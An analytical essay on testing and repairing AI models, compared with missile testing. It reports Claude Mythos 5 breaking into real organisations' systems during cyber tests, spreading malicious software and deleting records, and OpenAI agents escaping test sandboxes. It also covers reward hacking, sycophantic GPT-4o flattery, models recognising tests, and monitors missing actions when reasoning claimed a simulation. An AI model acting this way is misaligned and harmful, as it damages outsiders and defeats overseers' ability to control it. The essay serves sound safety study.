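A small training run has no exact equivalent among the ground tests of the 1950s because it tests a complete system in miniature, while missile engineers tested components at full size but separately from the rest of the missile. A small run lets developers see how data, settings and training method affect one another, but they may miss problems that appear only at full scale. The early part of a large run is closer to a captive test, since developers run the real system, compare its results with what they expected, and can stop with the chips intact.

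Some of this work is analysis done before a run. Yang and colleagues derived their corrections mathematically before testing them, and extending a scaling law is also a calculation. Language models can do some of the reasoning too. Zhao and colleagues gave two models descriptions of code changes that would take effect only later in a run. Both models correctly ranked the outcomes of all 36 pairs of runs that differed in such a change.

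But most of this is still trial and error, done more cheaply. Yang and colleagues searched for settings by trying random combinations, and scaling laws are fitted to results from real runs. In the invented example, a developer could repeat the set of three small runs about 900 times for the price of the large one, so it can afford for most of its ideas to fail. OpenAI's remark about tuning suggests that cost did push developers away from full-scale experiments, but that they mainly moved to smaller ones.

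Developers still need some large runs to check the predictions they make from small ones, much as the Missile Defense Agency needs flight tests to check its simulations. OpenAI compared GPT-4's final results with its forecasts partly to gain confidence in its training methods. A developer that made very few large runs would save money but have less evidence that its small runs were a reliable guide to large ones.

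## Does testing use up an AI model as it used up a missile?

Testing leaves a trained model unchanged, and developers can test many copies of it at once. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations with the company's GPT-5 series models.

Copying also removes the paradox Dombey saw in missile testing, where the missiles left in service had never flown. An AI developer can release the same file it tested. But users will ask questions that the testers didn't. A model also normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next.

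### The price of one more question

The average cost of finding a fault, as given earlier, is K = f/p + L, where f is the cost of a trial, p is the share of trials in which the fault shows, and L is any further loss. Suppose that it costs one cent in total for one model to answer a question and a second to check the answer, and that a bad answer in the laboratory harms nobody, so L is zero. The one-cent price and the number of daily questions in the table are illustrative.

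| How often the fault shows | Average cost of finding it in tests | Failures a day at a billion questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $10 million | 1 |

By comparison, finding a one-in-100 fault in a missile cost $200 million in the earlier example. Showing with 90 per cent confidence that a fault in an AI model appears less than once in a million questions would take 2.3 million faultless trials and cost $23,000.

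Developers could instead release the model and let users find the fault. Users pay for those trials, so the developer's cost is roughly L, the loss from the first failure. Searching beforehand is cheaper when f/p is less than L. If a public failure costs $1 million, developers should search for any fault more common than one in 100 million trials. This probably understates the case for searching, because a fault may do harm many times before anyone reports it. The formula also assumes the developer can still fix the fault after the first failure.

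More seriously, the one-cent trial is useful only if the test questions resemble real ones and the checker detects bad answers.

### Faults too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI's simulation deals with the first of these conditions by reusing real conversations. It removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts the undesirable answers. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the releases it studied, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that outside researchers could do something similar with public collections of chats.

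Reusing real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, which a missile could never do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, repeating that test won't reveal the problem.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that would still appear nearly 5,000 times a day.

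In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that never appear in the test. They started from the fact that a question that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. It can be measured by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

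Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n reaches, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n questions. The method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction. In an invented example, a developer measures the first two rows of this table and calculates the others.

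| Questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question | −log₁₀ of that chance | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 | Forecast |

The third column falls by a third at each step. A developer who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

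They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance.

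The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. With only ten data points, chance could greatly affect the results. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many questions as the test, while a real deployment could require forecasts for far more. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as testers, but attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

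Some newer methods try to measure rare behaviour with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then correcting for how much less likely the original is to give each answer. With 500 samples, this can estimate harmful-answer probabilities of about one in 10,000. Such an answer would have a 5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 500 ordinary samples.

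*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare bad answers in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produce the worst answers and searches for similar prompts that produce even worse ones. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the overall estimate, so three stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the study looked for overlong and repetitive answers, and its artificial prompts can't show how often these would occur in ordinary use.

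### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's tests missed a much more common fault in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to post-training. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

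The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so more test conversations would have done little good.

The warning may have been clearer than OpenAI's account suggests. The company writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too flattering and set up a channel to discuss the problem. It also reports that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

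OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas the Army stopped flying Jupiter missiles for months while it modified their pumps.

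OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates, including this one, too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user ratings looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In August it released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it.

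### Tests that reached real systems

A test can also do harm before a model's release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic could reach two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

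In September 2026 Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. In another incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

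In these tests L was well above zero, and outsiders bore part of it. Missile ranges had safety officers, but Anthropic had relied largely on how the test environment was configured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built afterwards, which blocks a suspicious action, ends the test and alerts a person.

Some of these break-ins went unnoticed for months. The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Missile engineers could not have searched back in this way, because they had only the readings they had chosen to record before launch.

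Anthropic's researchers still had the models and transcripts after each run, so they could restart a run just before a harmful action and change one thing. When they inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of the replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40 per cent. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An equivalent experiment on Atlas would have required repeatedly flying the last few seconds of a failed flight with a different valve.

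These replays helped change Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July it had considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. The replays were imperfect because another model simulated some of the responses and each replay started partway through a run that had already gone wrong.

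### What repairs cost and what they leave behind

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what these repairs cost in dollars, but the time they took is a rough guide to their relative cost.

| Repair | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hours |
| Restore an earlier version | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About a day |
| Add filters or monitors | Anthropic's test monitor, 2026 | Up to about a month |
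| Repeat some post-training | Five major GPT-4o updates in a year | One about every ten weeks |
| Pretrain a new model | Outside estimates for the largest runs | Three to four months |

A new pretraining run is also the only repair in the table that could cost another $160 million, the illustrative price of a large run. Neither company describes responding to these failures with a new pretraining run.

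Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint during post-training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards. Anthropic then changed the tasks and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the reward hacking began.

Changing a model's instructions or adding filters is quick, but it leaves the fault in the model. Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the 2026 incidents, and found that its cyberattack filters would have blocked the three it studied in depth. A more general filter would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of an internal research model's. Another monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning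 that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Further post-training can change the model itself. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a second branch with more exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for stopping. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 in the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new branch. Anthropic had left some of these exercises out of the released version's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

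It is less clear that the fault has gone. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent, far less often than Mythos 5 but more often than the older Opus 4.7, which did so in 22 per cent. Anthropic warns that the rates may be too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed that the setting was simulated.

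The scores could also overstate how well the newer models behave. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

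A repair is harder to trust when nobody knows what caused the fault. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the model's reckless behaviour. It trained another model on 80 such tasks that were open to reward hacking. In one simulation, that model attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did so. Behaviour learned in one set of tasks can therefore appear in very different ones, and a repair aimed at the original tasks may miss it.

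In some runs Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing and so make later faults harder to find.

Sycophancy may be similarly hard to remove. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might reduce it slightly, but that eliminating it would require larger changes to how developers train models.

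### What no repair can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its update because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Models are easy to copy, which makes them easy to test but also means that developers can't recall weights they have published. They can release a corrected version, but they can't delete other people's copies or make anyone switch. Commenting on the GPT-4o case, Marketing AI Institute quotes Roetzer's remark that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model.

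Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. The repository removed Mythos 5's malicious software within an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Anthropic can help the affected organisations change their passwords and restore deleted records, but the models have already seen the data.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of these conversations began before the April update, and the investigation doesn't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. Restoring an earlier version could protect other users, but it couldn't undo whatever harm ChatGPT had already done to these people.

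## Do expensive training runs push safety work towards prior analysis?

A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars may produce a model too weak to be worth releasing, or a strong model that behaves dangerously. The high cost gives the developer a clear reason to guard against a weak model, because the usual remedy is another run, but much less reason to guard against dangerous behaviour if the developer can correct it without starting again.

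### Weak models and dangerous models

Suppose that a planned model will have a certain fault with probability p, and that analysis before the run would find it with probability q. If nobody finds it, repairing the model later costs r. The fault also does harm worth H, and the developer bears a share s of that harm. If the developer can avoid a foreseen fault at no extra cost, the analysis is worth up to

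V = pq(r + sH)

The figures in this table are invented, with p set at 20 per cent and q at 50 per cent. A weak model forces the developer to repeat the run but harms nobody. Dangerous behaviour does $200 million of harm, of which the developer bears a tenth, and fixing the behaviour takes either $5 million of post-training or a new run.

| Fault | Value of analysis before a $160 million run | Value of analysis before a $1.6 billion run |
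|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $16 million | $160 million |
| Dangerous behaviour that post-training can repair | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Dangerous behaviour that only a new run can repair | $18 million | $162 million |

When a training run costs ten times as much, predicting that the model will be weak becomes ten times as valuable. The value of predicting repairable behaviour stays the same, although in practice it would rise somewhat because larger models cost more to post-train. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, that value would rise much further, to $20.5 million.

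The calculation also overstates the value of prior analysis, because a developer can test the finished model before releasing it. If those tests find the dangerous behaviour, the analysis would have saved only the cost of fixing it.

Developers have put a lot of work into forecasting performance. Researchers use scaling laws to predict loss, and they also try to predict what AI agents will be able to do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting agent capabilities. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as a model's overall performance across many benchmarks.

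Forecasts like these can help with safety when the danger comes from a model's abilities. A developer that expects its next model to be good at breaking into computers can secure its own systems before training begins. But the forecasts give little information about how a model will use its abilities. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a measure of text prediction can't show "what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that gives software access to a service).

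Even forecasts of ability have large gaps. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its pretraining losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI did predict some of GPT-4's programming scores, but these were scores on a test it already had.

### How a high price can help

Full-scale pretraining runs are rare, and developers have to settle the data, hardware and schedule beforehand. This gives a safety team a date by which to raise objections, which it would not have if researchers could start a full-scale run at any time.

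The case for prior analysis, on grounds of both price and safety, is probably strongest in the choice of training data. Knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining can be hard to remove afterwards, so a mistake in choosing the data is closer to the last row of the table. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so other safeguards were still needed.

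The clearest recent case of safety concerns delaying a training run is at Anthropic. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

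The price of the run does not seem to have been the motive. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $185 million a day, six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion. If the delay eventually cost the company even 2 per cent of that, the loss would be about the price of a $160 million run. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

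Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the delay to post-train them. That is possible, since the company's loss chart included three unreleased models by November. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would risk exposure by someone inside the company. Either way, Anthropic had judged that its precautions fell short of a standard, which is different from predicting a particular fault in the planned model.

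OpenAI's delays in 2026 followed evidence from models it had already trained. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cybersecurity test in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted development in July after disclosing the attack.

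In August, OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model, Astra, because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyberattack capabilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slowdown to a programme of more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research.

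OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again as AI developed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) adds that agents had escaped from an isolated test environment the weekend before, and that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

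| Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | An attack on an outside company during a test |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Preliminary evidence about a model in development |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Further incidents involving agents |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | A higher standard for security and alignment before pretraining |

Only Anthropic's delay fits the idea of doing safety work before a run. OpenAI's July and September pauses look more like fly-fix-fly, since the company changed its safeguards only after its agents failed.

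### Why developers may train first and repair later

Post-training, new instructions and monitors are much quicker than another pretraining run. A developer that expects to have these options has less reason to work out in advance how a model might misbehave. Relying on later fixes is sensible for small faults that appear quickly, since analysing every possible fault beforehand could take more work than fixing the few that occur.

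#### The price of starting again

The high price of a training run can also be a reason to release a flawed model. Suppose a finished model has a fault that only a new run could remove. Releasing it now would bring in $1 billion but cost the developer an expected $400 million in compensation and lost customers, leaving $600 million. A new run would cost $500 million and the delay would lose another $200 million in revenue, leaving $300 million, so the developer does better by releasing the flawed model.

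If a new run cost only $50 million, retraining would leave $750 million and be the better choice. The money already spent on the first run doesn't affect this comparison, though managers who approved it may be reluctant to admit they wasted it. A high price therefore encourages developers to look for serious faults before the run, but discourages them from retraining if they missed one.

The Air Force made a similar choice when it left faulty turbopumps in its finished missiles, and OpenAI did too when it kept a version of GPT-4o that its chief executive considered too flattering.

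#### Harm to other people

When a Thor was lost, the Air Force bore nearly all the cost of the vehicle, the damaged launch stand and the delay, so s in the formula was close to 1. It still launched Thors before captive tests were complete. Bearing the cost of a failure does not guarantee careful preparation, and an AI developer that bears only part of that cost has less reason to prepare.

Outsiders have already suffered some of the harm from AI tests. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack by OpenAI's models, and malicious software from one of Anthropic's tests ran on 15 outside systems. The developers also suffered, through investigations, bad publicity and lost time, so s was not zero.

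Missiles could harm outsiders too, especially if they carried nuclear warheads. The Air Force required hazard analysis in its contracts rather than relying on contractors' own interests to prevent an accidental launch.

Legal liability makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that AI companies should be responsible when their failure to take reasonable care causes harm, even if they have complied with AI legislation. But Amodei also wants regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up".

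A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October 2026. Anthropic could probably raise more, but a severe enough catastrophe would exceed anything it could pay, and any harm beyond that point would cost it nothing. Courts also act after the harm has happened, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused it.

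#### Competition

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. The filing also describes a risk of losing to competitors if Anthropic fails to automate AI research. Anthropic's six-week delay a month after the filing is some evidence against Mowshowitz's reading, although six weeks is a small concession compared with slowing down for years.

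OpenAI's leaders make the same point about competition. They wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Thor's managers also gave up ground testing to fly sooner, but they answered to a government that had accepted the risk. An AI company can gain customers by releasing early while people who never agreed to the risk bear part of it.

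### Learning from real models

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that developers have to learn about safety largely by building and studying models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers may be unable to study them without working with such systems. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper recommends agreeing on safeguards now, "learning from experience", and strengthening the rules as AI improves.

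The experience of missile engineers somewhat supports this argument. They needed flights to learn how a whole missile would behave, yet they understood rockets far better than AI developers understand how training produces a model's behaviour. Before Mythos 5 was trained, probably no one could have calculated how often a well-timed reminder would stop it from attacking a real system.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines this view with a call to slow down. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His outline for legislation includes risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on speed.

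Safety engineers can accept that a model's behaviour is unpredictable and still argue for hazard analysis. An engineer found the F-14's badly placed fuel vent just by working through the planned operation on paper. Likewise, before anyone trained the model, an engineer could have asked what would happen if one of Anthropic's test computers had a working internet connection.

This suggests that prior analysis is most useful for the equipment and procedures around a model, such as network connections, passwords, monitors and the authority to stop a test. But fault-tree calculations can mislead when a capable model is trying to get past these barriers, because the barriers may not fail independently. Suppose that two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, a model gets past both once in a million attempts. If a model that defeats the first has a 50% chance of defeating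 the second, it gets past both once in 2,000 attempts.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a reason not to trust such an analysis too much. Its engineers knew about the Hugging Face attack when they upgraded their security, but agents escaped again within months. Engineers need both testing and analysis, because an incident can reveal a route they overlooked, and analysis can then help them look for similar routes before another model finds them.

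### Failures that allow no second attempt

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that research should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails. People in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If the same process works for AI, ordinary engineering will probably deal with the safety problems, so most of the remaining danger comes from cases where the process doesn't work.

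Wentworth describes several ways trial and error could fail for AI. AI might become powerful so quickly that nobody has time for another attempt. A model might hide its faults, or its developers might not know what to look for. Because a bad answer can look good, rewarding a model for answers that people like could make hidden faults more common.

The evidence so far is mixed. Trial and error worked for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though with some harm to users. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its cybersecurity incidents, and GPT-5.2 could recognise traditional tests, which shows how a model might behave differently in the laboratory than in use. But researchers discovered both problems, so neither shows that developers can no longer learn from failures.

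Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can experiment safely only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but need methods that also work on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail on that system, they say, nobody will be left to apply the lesson. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

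A common reply is that AI improves through many intermediate models, so developers can check their methods on each one and never have to extrapolate very far. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradual progress still leads to a first system whose failure would be irreversible, and that this system may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how similar successive models are. If they are very similar, tests on current models are good evidence about later ones.

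According to Mowshowitz, Amodei believes that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of current systems in practice, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Prior analysis may not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think researchers understand AI well enough to design a safe superintelligence on paper, and they call for an international halt. Someone who agrees that the first failure could be final might still prefer careful experiments on weaker systems to analysis that nobody can check.

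Both Wentworth's argument and theirs depend on how bad a failure would be, and would be just as strong if training were free. Cheap runs might increase the risk by letting more people try. If each attempt at a very powerful system had an independent 5 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, ten attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It begins with a main claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon". The developer breaks this into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks the knowledge or that filters block dangerous answers, and supports each with tests or analysis. A reviewer can then challenge any weak step.

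*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. The developer can prepare much of the argument about controls before training, but the argument that the model would behave well depends heavily on studying the finished model.

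Regulators can ask for a safety case early. In Britain, the builder of a nuclear power station must present one before construction begins and revise it at later stages. For AI, an equivalent would be a preliminary case before pretraining, setting out the expected capabilities, the security of the computers and the results that would make the developer stop.

Some developers already do part of this work. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published safety frameworks name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers then test for these capabilities, perhaps by comparing how well novices complete a simulated attack with and without the model. Choosing the dangerous capabilities is prior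 analysis, but developers measure them on a trained model.

A safety case can also be written as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was written on the general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that it missed the fire hazard. An AI developer that has already paid for a large run would be similarly tempted to start from the conclusion it wanted.

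### Limits based on measured capability

*OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that AI companies might have to slow down as they automated more of their research and monitoring became less reliable. In November, Pachocki proposed a way to slow down, using pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as a common measure.

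Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. GPT-4o's log-perplexity was about 0.904. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, this drop would raise the model's typical probability for the correct next token from about 40 to about 50 per cent.

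Pachocki proposed that developers agree on how to evaluate such models and have independent-minded critics attack the safety cases for them "by the time they are first used". He also proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to methods that monitor a model's written reasoning.

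Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they tied the first threshold to whether people could still monitor what models do, but gave no number for it and didn't say who would enforce it.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which makes each token easier to predict. For example, two models could have the same total loss of 910 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this particular difference.

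Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that using it as a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that Anthropic was also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

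Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share several of these worries. They think post-training alone might turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry that methods discovered under a limit would pile up unused, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and set a standard that others could improve. They think it is harder to manipulate than a promise to write "a viable safety case", since it at least involves a definite number.

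Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of compute a company spends on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. A company could plan for this limit without knowing what its next model would be able to do.

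Pachocki's limits would require some safety work before training. A company would have to reach the monitoring milestone before it trained a model beyond the limit, but it would not have to analyse how that particular model might fail. To stay within the limit, it could predict the model's loss with a scaling law, or watch the loss during the run and stop at the limit. The safety case would be due by the model's first use, after the company had paid for the training.

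Kaplan's reply is about which capabilities to measure and how to stop companies evading a limit. Better measurements would help a developer decide when to slow down, but a capability score, like a loss figure, does not identify hazards. Anthropic's new waiting period also comes after training. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

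A rule could tie the price of a training run to safety more directly. If an outside body could bar a developer from using a model, even inside the company, an unsafe design might waste the whole run. The developer would then have nearly as much reason to predict a refusal as to predict a weak model, and more reason as runs became more expensive. This would work only if the outside body were willing to refuse an expensive model and the developer could not win approval with quick post-training that hid the fault.
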